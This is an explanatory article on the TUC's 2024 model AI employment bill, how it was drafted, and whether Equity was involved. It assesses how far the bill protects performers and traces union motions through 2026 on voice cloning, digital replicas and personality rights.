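# Equity and the TUC's work on AI: the taskforce, the 2024 employment rights bill and performers' demands

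## Who wrote the TUC's AI bill, and did Equity take part?

Equity is the British trade union for performers and other entertainment workers. In its *Evidence to the Public Bill Committee for the Employment Rights Bill* (December 2024), the union reported 50,000 members, including actors, singers, dancers, circus performers, comedians, puppeteers, models, stunt performers, voice artists, directors, designers and stage managers. They typically work on short contracts and move around often, and the company that hires them may exist for only one production. Some, such as audio artists and designers, are genuinely self-employed, so they have no employment protections. The average member earned £15,270 from the industry.

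The Trades Union Congress (TUC) is a federation that most large unions in England and Wales belong to, including Equity. In July 2026 it had 47 member unions with a total of 5.3 million members, according to the TUC's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). The TUC lobbies, campaigns and trains workplace representatives, but leaves most bargaining with employers to its member unions.

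In April 2024 the TUC published the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill, a model text on employers' use of AI to make decisions about workers, which it hoped would become law. Equity was already campaigning on AI by then, but it is not in the TUC's published lists of advisers. It may still have seen the drafts through a working group of 21 unions. The TUC does not name those unions in its account of the drafting.

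### How an affiliate gets the TUC to act

The TUC's affiliated unions set its policy at Congress, its annual meeting, where they vote on one another's motions. When several unions submit motions on the same subject, they usually merge them into a composite motion. The TUC's *C16 Artificial Intelligence* (2024), for instance, combines three motions. After Congress passes a motion, the General Council, which runs the TUC between Congresses, has to act on it and report back.

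The TUC's *General Council Report 2023* (2023) links many pieces of work to the numbered motions that called for them. In response to resolution 11, the TUC pressed the British and EU governments to let creative workers tour without barriers, and composite 8 led to a forthcoming policy paper on the self-employed. Motions were therefore already bringing questions that matter to performers onto the TUC's agenda before anyone drafted the AI bill.

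Equity's committees, its national and regional meetings and its governing Council all send motions to the union's annual conference, according to its summer magazine for members (Equity, 2024). The union must carry out any motion that wins a two-thirds majority or, sometimes, put it to a referendum. Some motions then go on to the TUC. At the May 2024 conference in Birmingham, Equity councillor Jassa Ahluwalia moved that producers, not performers, should pay the fees of casting directories, the online listings through which actors find work. Equity planned to take that motion to the TUC's Congress in September and ask other unions to support it.

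Unions can also influence TUC policy through working groups of union officers, which TUC staff convene on particular subjects. These groups can shape a policy long before it reaches a vote. When the TUC set one up in February 2023 on sector-wide pay agreements, it invited every affiliate to send someone. The TUC AI Working Group is a body of the same general kind. Affiliates can also try to influence a group's work through Congress motions. The National Union of Journalists submitted one, which the TUC has published, asking the General Council to widen the AI group's work.

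### The AI project before the taskforce

The bill grew out of a project that was then four years old. Mary Towers, the TUC policy officer who leads the working group, told a parliamentary group in January 2025 that the project originated in union motions at the 2019 Congress. The APPG on Modernising Employment's *Artificial Intelligence Meeting Minutes* (2025) do not record which unions moved the motions.

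The project's first publication, the TUC's *Technology managing people* (2020), established its focus on algorithmic management, the use of software to do a manager's job. Such software sifts CVs, allots shifts, rates performance, flags absences and sometimes helps decide who loses their job. The TUC reasoned that everyone had noticed machines replacing checkout staff and production-line workers, but hardly anyone was watching them replace supervisors. In a commentary with the same title as the report, the labour lawyer Joe Atkinson agreed that this second effect of AI on work was "often overlooked".

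The TUC surveyed nearly 1,000 people, mostly union members, about such tools, and warned that the survey was not representative. When it asked whether the tools might be in use at their workplace without their knowledge, 89 per cent of those who answered said yes or that they were not sure. Only 6 per cent of those who answered a question on consent said that anyone had asked for theirs. One worker described an automated system that started a sickness review while ignoring the doctors' notes on file. In a separate, representative poll of 2,133 workers by the firm BritainThinks, just 28 per cent were comfortable with technology making decisions about people at work.

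Focusing on management decisions also had a legal advantage. Decisions to hire, discipline or dismiss someone already engage rights to equality, privacy and data protection, so lawyers had existing law to build on. But this focus had a disadvantage for performers that probably nobody considered at the time. The most responses to the TUC's survey came from education, public administration, and health and social care. An actor's worry that a producer will copy her voice or face is a different problem from a bad decision by an automated manager, and the project had chosen to focus on automated management three years before the drafting began.

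The working group already existed in 2020, with around 20 members drawn from affiliates, international unions and the law. Personnel Today's *Taskforce launched to address punitive use of AI in staff monitoring* describes a "taskforce" of union representatives and legal experts that the TUC was then launching. This was an earlier effort, separate from the 2023 taskforce that managed the bill.

Robin Allen and Dee Masters, two barristers who run the AI Law Consultancy at Cloisters Chambers in London, wrote the legal half of the project. Their report came out in March 2021 with four case studies and 17 recommendations, according to *Technology Managing People* (2021), a notice of the report by the law firm Lewis Silkin. They found that existing law did too little to make automated decisions transparent, stop discriminatory algorithms, share power over data or give workers a say. The TUC turned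 these findings into a political programme the same year in a manifesto, *Dignity at Work and the AI Revolution*.

On 17 May 2023 Mick Whitley, a Labour backbencher, asked the House of Commons for leave to bring in a bill on AI and workers' rights. In his speech, published in Hansard as *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Workers’ Rights)* (2023), he praised the TUC's working group by name and said he was drawing on its manifesto. His bill would have obliged employers to consult staff and unions before introducing AI, and put the burden of proof on employers in discrimination claims about decisions made by AI. It would also have given workers a right to human review of high-risk decisions and a right to disconnect from work. Whitley told the House he was "realistic about its chances of becoming law" and hoped at least to start a conversation. The Commons gave the bill a formal first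 reading and scheduled the second for that November.

### Drafting the bill

The TUC launched its own attempt a few months later. The Canary's *Workers and employers are ‘crying out for certainty’* (2023) dates the announcement to 4 September, the week before that year's Congress. The AI taskforce consisted of three organisations: the TUC, which led it; the AI Law Consultancy, which did the drafting; and the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, a Cambridge University research centre, which acted as secretariat. A Special Advisory Committee of outsiders would comment on the drafts. Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, and Gina Neff, the Minderoo Centre's executive director, co-chaired the committee.

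At the launch the TUC named four MPs who would sit on the committee: David Davis, Darren Jones, Chris Stephens and Whitley. They came from the Conservatives, Labour and the Scottish National Party, according to Computer Weekly's *TUC launches AI taskforce for workers’ rights and societal benefit*. The other members included five unions, the technology trade body TechUK, the personnel managers' institute CIPD, the British Computer Society and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI.

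The TUC's background paper *The AI Bill project* gives the timetable. The taskforce and the committee met three times at Congress House, the TUC's London headquarters, on 21 September 2023, 23 November 2023 and 6 February 2024. Before each meeting the committee received the latest draft and could send written comments. Members then debated the draft at the meeting, and afterwards Allen, Masters and their colleagues amended it and sent it round again. They finished on 20 February. On 5 March the TUC's Executive Committee approved the bill for publication, and the TUC published it on 18 April with an evening launch at Congress House.

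If the committee had a draft before its first meeting, as that description implies, Allen and Masters produced it within 17 days of the launch. That is fast for a bill of this size, and easier to understand if they started from their own 2021 report and the manifesto. A draft that early also suggests that the committee refined a design it had not chosen. Nobody disputes that Allen and Masters drafted the bill, but the partners describe their roles in the project a little differently. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Draft law calls for protections at work when employers use AI* (2024) lists the centre as a co-producer of the bill, while the TUC credits it with helping to run the project.

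The TUC took sole responsibility for the policy in the bill and warned readers not to attribute it to the organisations that had advised, so sitting on the committee did not mean endorsing the bill.

### Was Equity among the advisers?

Equity probably did not sit on the Special Advisory Committee. The TUC has published the committee's membership at least three times, in the launch announcement, the background paper, and Allen and Masters' introduction to the *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill*. Each list names the same five unions, and Equity is not among them. They are Prospect, whose members are mostly professionals and specialists; Community, which began among steelworkers; the Communication Workers Union; the shopworkers' union USDAW; and the general union GMB. The two later lists also name UTAW, the Communication Workers Union's technology branch.

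All three lists may be incomplete, because each introduces its names with some form of the word "include". The TUC did leave names out of at least one, since the Institute for the Future of Work appears in the later list in the background paper but not in the one in the introduction to the bill. But if Equity had been a member, the TUC would have had to omit it all three times while naming the same five unions, which is hard to believe.

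Entertainment workers had one possible representative, the attendee from Prospect. The union includes Bectu, which organises technicians, crew and other behind-the-scenes staff in film, television and theatre. Like Equity's members, Bectu's do freelance and short-term work, but most are not the people whose faces and voices are at risk of being copied. Prospect also had its own reasons to attend, having surveyed workers about data and surveillance for several years. It is not known whether its representative raised anything on Bectu's behalf.

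If Equity took part, it more likely did so through the working group. The TUC sent the group's 21 unions all the paperwork at every round and invited written comments, so any union in it had a real chance to influence the text. The TUC had 48 affiliates when the drafting started, so a union picked at random would have had slightly less than an even chance of belonging. But Equity was already active on AI and had good reason to send somebody. In June 2023, three months before the taskforce, it released a toolkit on members' legal rights and a template contract for AI work, and its official Liam Budd told Euronews (2023) that the government needed to regulate the technology properly. However, the group dealt with algorithmic management, while Equity was concentrating on contracts and performers' control over recordings of their work. It is somewhat more likely than not that Equity belonged,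 but this is a guess based on circumstances.

Equity did take part in separate union research on AI while the bill was being drafted. Between July and November 2023, the Wales TUC, the TUC's Welsh arm, held seven focus groups and a briefing with 56 officials, representatives and union members to find out how AI was affecting them. They came from 19 unions, including Equity, Bectu, the Musicians' Union and the Writers' Guild of Great Britain. The research followed from a resolution of the Wales TUC's own congress in 2022. Connected by Data, a campaign group that supported the research, also had a seat on the Special Advisory Committee. Something an Equity member said in a focus group could have reached the drafters that way, though neither body claims that it did.

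Equity's summer 2024 magazine, published a few months after the bill, offers weak evidence that Equity did not take part. The issue was about how members steer their union, and it explained how Equity takes its causes to the TUC. It covered AI in negotiations with film and television producers and in new guidance for video games, but did not mention the bill, the taskforce or the working group. Aegis, a small finance union that was not on the committee lists either, did tell its members about the bill. It reported that its assistant general secretary had gone to the launch, and it linked the bill to its own campaigning at the previous year's Congress. Equity might have been expected to claim some credit if it had contributed, but a few paragraphs of comment from a policy officer would not be much of a story for a members' magazine.

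There is no evidence to support even a guess about whether Equity sent in comments. Unions in the group received the papers and a deadline, but a busy one could easily have sent nothing. The TUC's account of the project includes neither the group's membership list, which would show whether Equity belonged, nor the written comments, which would show whether it responded.

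## What would the bill do, and would it protect performers?

Many Equity members would gain rights from the bill. For example, an actor could ask why software had rejected her audition and have a person review the decision. But the bill would do almost nothing about the copying of performers' voices and faces, and it would give no rights to people who are genuinely self-employed.

### Which decisions count

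Most of the bill applies only to high-risk decision-making. Allen and Masters' text defines this as any decision by an employer or its agent about an employee, worker or jobseeker that AI takes or supports and that could have legal or "other similarly significant effects" on that person. A manager's decision is still covered if she reads an AI ranking and then makes up her own mind, because the AI supported the decision.

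To limit arguments about what is significant, Schedule 2 of the bill lists activities that count as high-risk unless the employer proves otherwise. They include recruitment, pay, working hours, discipline, dismissal, references, performance assessment and surveillance of people's movements.

Allen and Masters' explanatory notes use examples to show what the bill covers. It covers a supermarket's software that sets shifts by predicting footfall, even if the software uses no data about the staff. It does not cover a bottle factory's software that decides how many bottles to make each month, as long as this has no effect on anyone's shifts. It also does not cover filtering data in a spreadsheet.

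### What employers would have to do

Before using AI for high-risk decisions, an employer would have to carry out a Workplace AI Risk Assessment. It would describe the system, its logic, the data it uses and how its makers built it. It would also set out the risks to people's rights under health and safety, human rights, equality and data protection law, and what the employer will do about them. The employer would have to repeat the assessment at least every 12 months, each time also examining the system's record, including its errors, any harm it has caused and how often people have changed its decisions. In one example from the notes, a manager checks a tenth of a warehouse system's safety alerts against CCTV to see how many were false.

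The employer must share the assessment with the employees and workers the system may affect, and discuss their concerns, at least a month before the high-risk decisions begin. The employer does not need their agreement. It must also keep a register of its high-risk systems that staff and jobseekers can read, and add each system within three months of first using it.

Anyone a decision might disadvantage could ask for a free written explanation of how it affected them personally. They would have three months from learning of the decision to ask, and the employer would have 28 days to reply. They would also have six months to request reconsideration by a trained person with the power to change the decision. The employer could refuse either request if it was vexatious, or if it was "not reasonably practicable" to provide an explanation. The second exception makes little sense for reconsideration,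 since a person can review a decision without being able to explain the software. The drafters may have carried it over by mistake from the section on explanations. As the text stands, employers could refuse human review of decisions that involve the most opaque systems.

People could take breaches of these duties to an employment tribunal, where the employer would have to show it had complied. The bill leaves the maximum compensation for ministers to set.

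The bill would also ban the use of emotion recognition technology in high-risk decisions that could disadvantage someone. This software infers a person's attention, emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as images of their face. The law firm Linklaters pointed out that the European Union's AI Act bans similar systems at work and carries much heavier penalties. A company that breaks the EU ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the TUC bill, a company would owe whatever compensation a tribunal considered just, up to the maximum.

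The bill would make discrimination claims involving AI easier to win. Normally a claimant must first present facts that suggest discrimination, which is hard if nobody can see how the software works. The bill would instead make the employer prove that neither the system nor the people using it had discriminated. An employer that could not prove this would still have a defence if it had neither created nor modified the system, had audited it for discrimination before use, and had monitored safeguards in place. This defence is quite generous. In one of the notes' examples, software often puts a woman on inferior projects and her employer cannot explain why. The employer still wins because it audited the system and assesses its effects every year, though the woman might have a claim against the supplier.

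Dismissing an employee would be automatically unfair if the main reason was unfair reliance on high-risk decision-making. This protection would start on the employee's first day, whereas most unfair dismissal claims in 2024 required two years' service. Employees would also get a right to disconnect. An employer could not require them to work or answer messages outside their agreed hours, except in a genuine emergency or where a collective or workforce agreement allowed it.

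Unions could request the data about their members that an employer uses for AI decisions, going back up to a year. The employer would have two months to supply it, normally in anonymised form. Employers would also have to consult a recognised union, or other employee representatives if there was none, at least a month before high-risk decision-making began and every 12 months afterwards. The TUC modelled this duty to consult on the existing one for collective redundancies.

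### Who would get these rights

How much of this applies to a performer depends on her employment status. An employee has a contract of employment. Workers include employees and anyone else who agrees to do work personally, unless the other party is a client or customer of their own business. Both definitions follow existing law. The category of jobseeker is new and covers anyone actively looking for a job as an employee or worker. It is broader than "applicant" because software can screen people's online profiles before they apply.

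| Right or duty | Employees | Other workers | Jobseekers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Direct consultation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Access to the register | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation and human reconsideration | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on detrimental emotion recognition | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reversed burden of proof in discrimination claims | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protection from unfair dismissal | Yes | No | No |
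| Right to disconnect | Yes | No | No |
| Consultation through a union or other representatives | Yes | No | No |
| Union access to members' data | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

The last row is unclear because the bill's overview mentions only employees and workers, while the section on data covers all union members whose relevant data an employer holds. The right to disconnect is similarly unclear, because only employees have it but another clause also protects workers from punishment for using it.

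Performers who are workers would therefore get most of the individual rights. However, the bill would let ministers remove or weaken many of them for microbusinesses, which it defines as employers with fewer than ten employees. This power would cover the risk assessment, direct consultation, the register, explanations, human reconsideration and the union's access to data.

The exemption could matter more in entertainment than in most industries, because producers often set up a company for a single production. Since the bill counts a company's employees but not its workers, a company with a cast of 40 on workers' contracts and a handful of office employees might qualify as a microbusiness. Ministers could prevent this when they wrote the exemption, because the bill lets them make different rules for different purposes, but they would not have to.

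### Three invented cases

These cases are illustrations, and a tribunal might see the details differently.

Suppose an actor sends in an audition tape for a stage role that would make her a worker. The producer's casting director runs 2,000 tapes through software, which ranks hers so low that nobody watches it. She is a jobseeker, the casting director is the producer's agent, and the bill presumes that recruitment decisions are high-risk, so the producer should have assessed the software before using it. The actor could ask for an explanation, and then for someone to watch the tape. According to the notes, an employer might be unable to explain why one person among a million users of a website never saw a job advert, but the producer would have a much weaker excuse with 2,000 tapes. If she believed that the software had marked her down because of her race, the producer would have to prove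 otherwise or rely on the audit defence.

She might also have a claim about emotion recognition. If the software scored how frightened she looked in a scene, she could argue it was inferring her emotions from her face. The producer would reply that it was assessing her acting, and it is unclear from the definition who would be right.

The actor's main difficulty would be time. The producer could wait three months before putting the software on its register, and by then the show might have opened. Even if she asked at once, 28 days is a long time in casting. The tribunal could not give her the part, only award her money. The other safeguards also fit short productions badly. A company set up for one show may have no staff to consult when it starts casting, and may close before the first 12-month review of the software's decisions for errors.

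The producer of a long-running show might use cameras and software to score the precision of a dancer on a worker's contract every night, then use the scores to decide whose contracts to renew. The bill presumes that this is high-risk because it is both surveillance and performance assessment. The producer would have to share its risk assessment with the dancers and consult them before the scoring began. If the dancer's contract was not renewed because of his scores, he could demand an explanation and a human review, and claim compensation if he did not get them.

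Because the dancer is not an employee, he could not claim unfair dismissal. The producer would not have to consult Equity about the system unless it also affected employees. Equity could still raise the cameras in negotiations, since it has well-established collective agreements in theatre, and it could request anonymised data on its members' scores. If ministers exempted the production company as a microbusiness, the dancer would have little protection beyond the discrimination rules and the ban on emotion recognition.

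The third performer is a self-employed narrator who records audiobooks for a publisher. The publisher clones her voice from her recordings and sells new audiobooks narrated by the clone. If the publisher is a client of her business, she is not a worker. She is also not a jobseeker when she looks for more narration on the same terms, because the bill defines a jobseeker's "employment" as work as an employee or worker. She might persuade a tribunal that she was a worker, perhaps because she depended on that one publisher for her income.

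Even if she were an employee, she would have a second problem, because cloning a voice is not a decision about a worker. The bill's definition of AI includes systems that generate sound, and a risk assessment must describe how the system's makers obtained their training data. But these provisions only matter if the employer uses the system to make or support a high-risk decision. The voice generator makes audiobooks rather than decisions about workers, much as the factory in the notes makes bottles.

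The bill would cover part of the narrator's case if she were an employee and the publisher used AI to work out which narrators it could replace, then dismissed her on the AI's recommendation. That would count as a high-risk decision, and she could challenge how the publisher chose her. She still could not use the bill to stop the publisher from selling audiobooks in her voice.

The bill has no clause on copyright, likeness or digital replicas (AI-generated copies of a person's voice, face or body). Schedule 1 lists the statutes that help to define a legal effect, but it omits the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, which contains performers' existing rights in their recordings. The bill does not create personality rights, which would let people control the use of their voice and likeness. It also leaves employers free to replace someone with AI, although it regulates any AI-supported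 decision about that person made in the process.

### The self-employment gap

In December 2024 Equity told Parliament that self-employed audio artists and designers lack employment protections and have little ability to take industrial action, even though in audiobooks, for example, they largely depend on a handful of companies. Equity's evidence did not discuss AI, but a narrator in that position may find it hard to refuse a contract that allows voice cloning.

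Status can also change from one job to the next. Quinton (2026), in *Monthly tax returns would be a curse*, told Congress that freelance journalists often move between employment, self-employment and limited companies several times in a year. An actor could likewise be a worker in a play and self-employed in a recording studio in the same week. She would have the bill's rights only in the play, even if both companies used the same software to choose between performers.

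Equity proposed *Motion 07 Support for fully self-employed workers* at the TUC Congress in September 2026, with amendments from Prospect, Community and the Royal College of Podiatry. The motion welcomed the Employment Rights Act 2025 but objected that the genuinely self-employed still lacked bereavement leave, parental leave and parental pay. It also called on the government to keep its promises to consult on a right to a written contract and on extending protections for health and safety and against blacklisting. Prospect's amendment added sick pay and better pensions. Congress carried the motion unanimously, according to *TUC backs NUJ on tech tax and BBC* (2026), a report in The Freelance, the magazine of the National Union of Journalists' London Freelance Branch.

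Two of the motion's demands could help the narrator, although it does not mention AI and would not extend the TUC bill to the self-employed. A right to a written contract might at least clarify what a publisher could do with her recordings. The motion also sought protection for self-employed people whom companies punish for taking part in lawful industrial action. If narrators jointly refused to sign cloning clauses, that protection could make it harder for publishers to retaliate by no longer hiring them.

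### The case for a narrow bill

The TUC had good reasons to write a narrower bill than performers might have wanted. Its project had been about algorithmic management from the start, and a poll just before the launch suggested that the public shared its concerns. YouGov surveyed 2,324 adults on 4 and 5 April 2024 and asked the 1,451 who had jobs about work. The TUC reported that 69 per cent of them thought employers should have to consult staff before introducing technologies such as AI. Majorities also opposed using AI to make decisions about performance and bonuses (71 per cent), hiring (77 per cent) and firing (86 per cent). The bill would still allow AI in all these decisions if employers followed the rules. The published results do not cover digital replicas, so it is unclear whether people cared less about them.

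A narrow bill was also easier to draft and defend, because it could build on existing law. The notes describe an approach that tries "not to be overly prescriptive", and Linklaters presented the bill similarly, as a framework that addresses only high-risk and prohibited uses. Rules on copyright and likeness would have drawn different objections from AI developers, publishers and record companies. The TUC might never have finished a bill that included them, because its advisory committee ranged from unions to a technology trade body.

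Employment law is also poorly suited to dealing with many forms of cloning. A company that copies a narrator's voice may never have had a contract with her. She would need rights she could use against anyone, whereas the TUC bill mostly sets out duties that employers owe to their own staff and applicants. The bill would also help performers in jobs outside the entertainment industry, where they would have the same rights as everyone else. Many probably have such jobs, because most performers earn so little from the industry.

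These arguments are good reasons to leave digital replicas to another law, but less convincing reasons to exclude the self-employed altogether. If a publisher used software to reject a narrator's audition, the narrator would need an explanation as much as the stage actor would, and the publisher could provide one just as easily. A right for all self-employed people could be too broad, since it could also cover a plumber whose quote an AI system had turned down. The drafters could have dealt with that by extending a few rights, such as explanation and human review, to individuals who sell their own labour and depend on a few companies for most of their income.

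## How did performers' concerns become TUC policy?

Performers' concerns entered TUC policy in stages, first through other unions. In 2023 and 2024 the Musicians' Union and Artists' Union England got creators' demands on consent and pay into Congress motions on AI. The TUC published a manifesto for creative workers in early 2025, and that September Congress passed a motion that Equity had moved. Equity's main addition was a demand for personality rights, which it had been putting to the government since 2022.

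### What Equity's members reported

The demand goes back at least to Equity's *Stop AI Stealing the Show* (2022), the report behind the union's campaign of the same name. Equity surveyed people in the performing arts between 30 November 2021 and 4 January 2022 and received 430 responses. Thirty-six per cent of respondents had seen adverts for work involving AI, rising to 61 per cent among audio artists, but only 18 per cent had done such work. Among those who had, performance capture was the most common kind. About a quarter had worked on synthetic or replica voices, and a similar share had helped create an AI avatar.

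Among those who had done AI work, 79 per cent felt they had not fully understood their rights before signing the contract, but that figure represents only about 60 people. Performers who had already had trouble with AI also had more reason to answer, so the survey is a poor guide to how common these problems were. It is better evidence of what respondents wanted. New legal protection against AI reproducing a performance without consent was favoured by 93 per cent. Overall, 65 per cent thought AI threatened jobs in the performing arts, rising to 93 per cent among audio artists.

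The written answers show how performers lost control of their work. One respondent took part in a recording session without knowing it was for voice synthesis. Another had a body scan for visual effects, then found that the production company could reuse the scan in related media. A third grew suspicious when an AI company asked for 30 minutes of audio as an audition.

Equity argued that the law gave performers no clear right over AI-generated imitations of their voices. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 lets performers refuse to have a performance recorded and control copies of the recording. But it does not prohibit imitation, and a voice generator can produce new speech that sounds like a narrator without reproducing any of her recordings. She might still have a claim if the developer copied her recordings to train the system.

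The union asked the government to extend performers' rights to synthetic performances, as Mathilde Pavis, a legal scholar at the University of Exeter, had recommended. It also wanted "image rights", an older name for personality rights, which would cover a person's name, likeness and other identifying features. People could register these rights, as they can in Guernsey, and the rights would continue after death.

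David Holt, an actor and voice artist with more than 35 years' experience, later had the kind of problem that Equity had described. In 2023 he discovered that Uberduck, an American text-to-speech platform, was offering his voice to customers without his permission or any offer of payment. Holt threatened the company with action from Equity and got the voice removed. He called himself lucky in his account, which the TUC published with its manifesto, but mentioned no compensation for the time his voice was on sale. The dispute apparently ended without a court deciding whether Uberduck had broken the law.

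The TUC also published the case of Leonor Lemee, a bilingual voice artist. In December 2023 she agreed a fee for a job with a major American company, then received a contract that gave away full AI rights to her voice and likeness forever. When she objected, the company's British supplier offered her another £1,000 to sign it unchanged. She and one colleague refused, and both lost the work. About ten actors were on the job, but she could not find out who most of the others were, so they could not bargain together.

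Holt needed a right he could use against a company he had never dealt with. Lemee could already say no, but doing so cost her thousands of pounds. A new right over her voice would not have helped her much if she had to sign it away to get the job.

Equity was also one of four union partners in the later CREAATIF study, which covered 335 freelance creative workers. The sample was smaller than that of Equity's own survey, but it included creative occupations besides performing.

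### Other unions' motions in 2023 and 2024

The 2023 Congress met a week after the TUC announced its AI taskforce. Its agenda included a composite motion on AI that combined four motions and three amendments. The Communication Workers Union moved it, the Musicians' Union seconded it, and the National Union of Journalists (NUJ), Aegis, USDAW, Community and Artists' Union England supported it. The TUC's page for the composite does not include the result of the vote.

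Equity is not among the seven unions on the list. Those unions match the seven motions and amendments, so the list probably names every union that had contributed text. Equity's absence would then mean that it had not submitted any, not that it disagreed.

Much of the composite is about consultation, surveillance and retraining, but it also contains detailed demands for creators. It said that when music was licensed for training AI, the people who made it, and not only the companies that held the rights, should be able to decide whether to allow it. They should also receive a fair share of the money. Both rights should be "unwaivable", meaning that musicians could not sign them away in a contract. The demand was about musical works and almost certainly came from the Musicians' Union, but Lemee lacked an unwaivable right three months later.

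The composite also called for consent and payment for creators in general, and for labels on anything made by AI. The TUC bill, published seven months later, included none of these demands.

In 2024 Unite moved the AI composite, C16, with Accord, a finance union, as seconder and Artists' Union England as the only supporter. Congress carried it. The composite congratulates the TUC on its AI bill and backs a law on employers' use of AI. Separately from that law, it calls for legislation to protect creative workers' intellectual property, for consent and payment for creators, and for labels on AI products.

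The wording on consent, payment and labelling is almost the same in both years. Artists' Union England is the only union on both lists, so it probably wrote those lines. Accounts of the TUC's AI work give little attention to this small union of visual artists, but it kept creators' concerns in the 2024 composite when the other two sponsors focused mainly on other industries.

Equity was missing again in 2024, when its planned motion was about casting directory fees. Neither composite motion included a demand for rights over a person's voice or likeness.

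### The creative workers' manifesto

The TUC published *AI for Creative Workers* in early 2025, while the government was consulting on copyright and AI. The government's preferred plan included a text and data mining exception to copyright law, which would let developers train AI on protected works without permission unless the owners opted out. The TUC instead wanted an opt-in system, in which commercial developers would have to get workers' permission first.

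The TUC also wanted developers to pay creative workers fairly for training AI on their work, including work the developers had already used. It asked for transparency about training data, so that people could find out whether a system had used their work or image. It wanted labels to distinguish AI output from human work. It called for new likeness rights to protect people from deepfakes that used their voice or image without permission, and for stronger rights for workers to be credited as the author or performer of their work.

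Under these proposals, people could withdraw their consent and have their content removed from training datasets, according to Alice Gillie's *Artificial Intelligence for Creative Workers*, a summary published by the law firm Burges Salmon. The TUC also proposed safeguards against unfair contract terms, which would help someone in Lemee's position more than a likeness right alone. Deleting a recording from a dataset does not remove what a model has already learned from it, and it is unclear how developers would do that.

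The manifesto also proposes a creative industry AI taskforce, in which creative workers, unions, technologists and the government would work together on the risks and opportunities of AI. It would be separate from the 2023 taskforce that produced the bill.

| | TUC bill, April 2024 | Creative workers' manifesto, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Employers' decisions about workers | Use of people's work, voice and image |
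| Consent | Employers consult but need no agreement | Developers need permission before training |
| Payment | Tribunal compensation for breaches | Payment for past and future training |
| Transparency | Risk assessments and a register of systems | Disclosure of training data and labels on AI output |
| Voice and likeness | No provision | New rights against unauthorised deepfakes |
| Enforcement | Employment tribunals | An independent regulator, with strong legal sanctions |
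| Form | A full draft law | Values and policy proposals |

The manifesto therefore filled most of the gaps that the bill had left for performers, but in much less detail. A lawyer can work out from the bill who could make a claim, when and against whom. The TUC's demand for likeness rights, for example, leaves open whether a soundalike would count as a copy, how long protection would last and whether a performer could sell the right outright.

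The manifesto also covers teachers, academics and other people who make text, images or recordings at work, because the TUC counted them as creative workers. That gave unions outside entertainment a reason to support it. For example, a lecturer whose university keeps recordings of her teaching might worry as much as an actor about being copied by AI.

The TUC's launch announcement does not identify who wrote the manifesto, but it includes statements from Paul W Fleming, Equity's general secretary, and Emma Reeves, chair of the Writers' Guild of Great Britain. Fleming urged the government to adopt the manifesto in place of its own proposals. Equity also supplied the two case studies, Holt's and Lemee's. The union was clearly close to the project and probably commented on the text, though its help with publicity does not prove that it did.

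### Equity's motion in 2025

In May 2025 Equity's annual conference, in Derry, voted unanimously to take a motion on AI to the TUC, according to UKTN's *Artists call on trade unions to back AI protections*. Feyesa Wakjira, an actor and Equity councillor, told delegates that artists who agreed to work with AI must give informed consent and be paid fairly. Equity wanted performers to be able to set terms for its use rather than to keep AI out of entertainment.

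The text is in the TUC's *Motion 62 Generative AI and creative workers’ rights* (2025). Equity asked the TUC to do four things:

- campaign for the creative workers' manifesto in full
- lobby for personality rights, so that artists could protect and license their voice, likeness and other aspects of their image
- press for better enforcement of data protection law against generative AI
- campaign against the text and data mining exception.

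The data protection demand could have brought results sooner than the others because it relied on existing law. A recording of an identifiable person's voice can be personal data, so a performer may be able to ask a company what data it holds about them and object to how the company uses that data. Equity wanted the regulator to act on such cases.

All four demands went almost word for word into composite motion C10, which Congress passed in September. Equity moved it and the Musicians' Union seconded it, with support from the NUJ, Artists' Union England and Prospect. The TUC's *C10 AI and the creative industries* contains 17 demands, most of them from unions other than Equity.

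Two of the demands came from Prospect, which had amended Equity's motion. The union wanted ethical guidelines on generative AI for backstage and technical workers, and protection for them where copyright didn't apply. Personality rights would do little for a lighting technician whose job disappears, because she can be replaced without anyone copying her face or voice. Three other demands are specific to musicians, including a right to raise old royalty rates and a right to reclaim work from record labels after a certain period. Another supports the NUJ's AI campaign.

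Four of the demands, on creative workers' copyright, transparency, job losses and international work, closely resemble ones that Artists' Union England submitted again the following year. The other three could have come from more than one of the unions. Artists' Union England also wrote C10's criticisms of the government, which appear in the TUC's *Motion 67 AI and worker protection*. They include the government's delay in introducing an AI bill and its refusal to sign an international statement on AI in February 2025.

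These unions wanted different things from AI. Equity's proposal would create something that performers could license, which could lead to more digital replicas, though these would be paid for. C10 also calls on the TUC to campaign for the government to limit the expansion of AI. The NUJ had different concerns, and the composite accepts AI in journalism only as an assistive tool under human oversight. A composite can include all these positions because unions only have to agree to vote for the whole text, but the TUC would have to choose between them if it ever drafted a law.

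### Digital replicas in 2026

Equity raised the subject again in *Motion 64 New rights to address AI-generated digital replicas*, which it submitted for the TUC's September 2026 Congress. Equity reported that many performers, particularly voice artists, had made recordings for one purpose and then found that a company had cloned their voice for another. It said that data protection and intellectual property law gave only "uncertain and patchy" protection.

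The motion explains more fully than C10 how personality rights would work. Performers could license a digital replica within agreed limits, and anyone, performer or not, could object to a harmful one. Enforcement would resemble copyright enforcement. If a person notified a platform of an unauthorised replica, the platform would have to take it down, and the person could also claim compensation if the use was commercial. Existing collective bargaining would support the licensing.

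Under such a system, Holt could have sent Uberduck a notice instead of threatening it, and claimed money for the period when it offered his voice. He might still have struggled to enforce a British right against an American company, which the motion does not address. The last part of the proposal matters most in Lemee's case. If Equity had negotiated a standard licence with the companies that hire voice artists, she would not have had to argue about the clause alone.

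Equity's thinking had changed since 2022. The motion leaves out rights after death and a register like Guernsey's, which would have meant more paperwork and perhaps fees for people who earn little from performing. It gives more attention to people outside the industry and notes that women are especially likely to be the subject of degrading deepfakes. Equity (2026) made the same argument on 30 September, after the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, promised to tackle abusive images online. Fleming said that everyone faced these risks, not just public figures.

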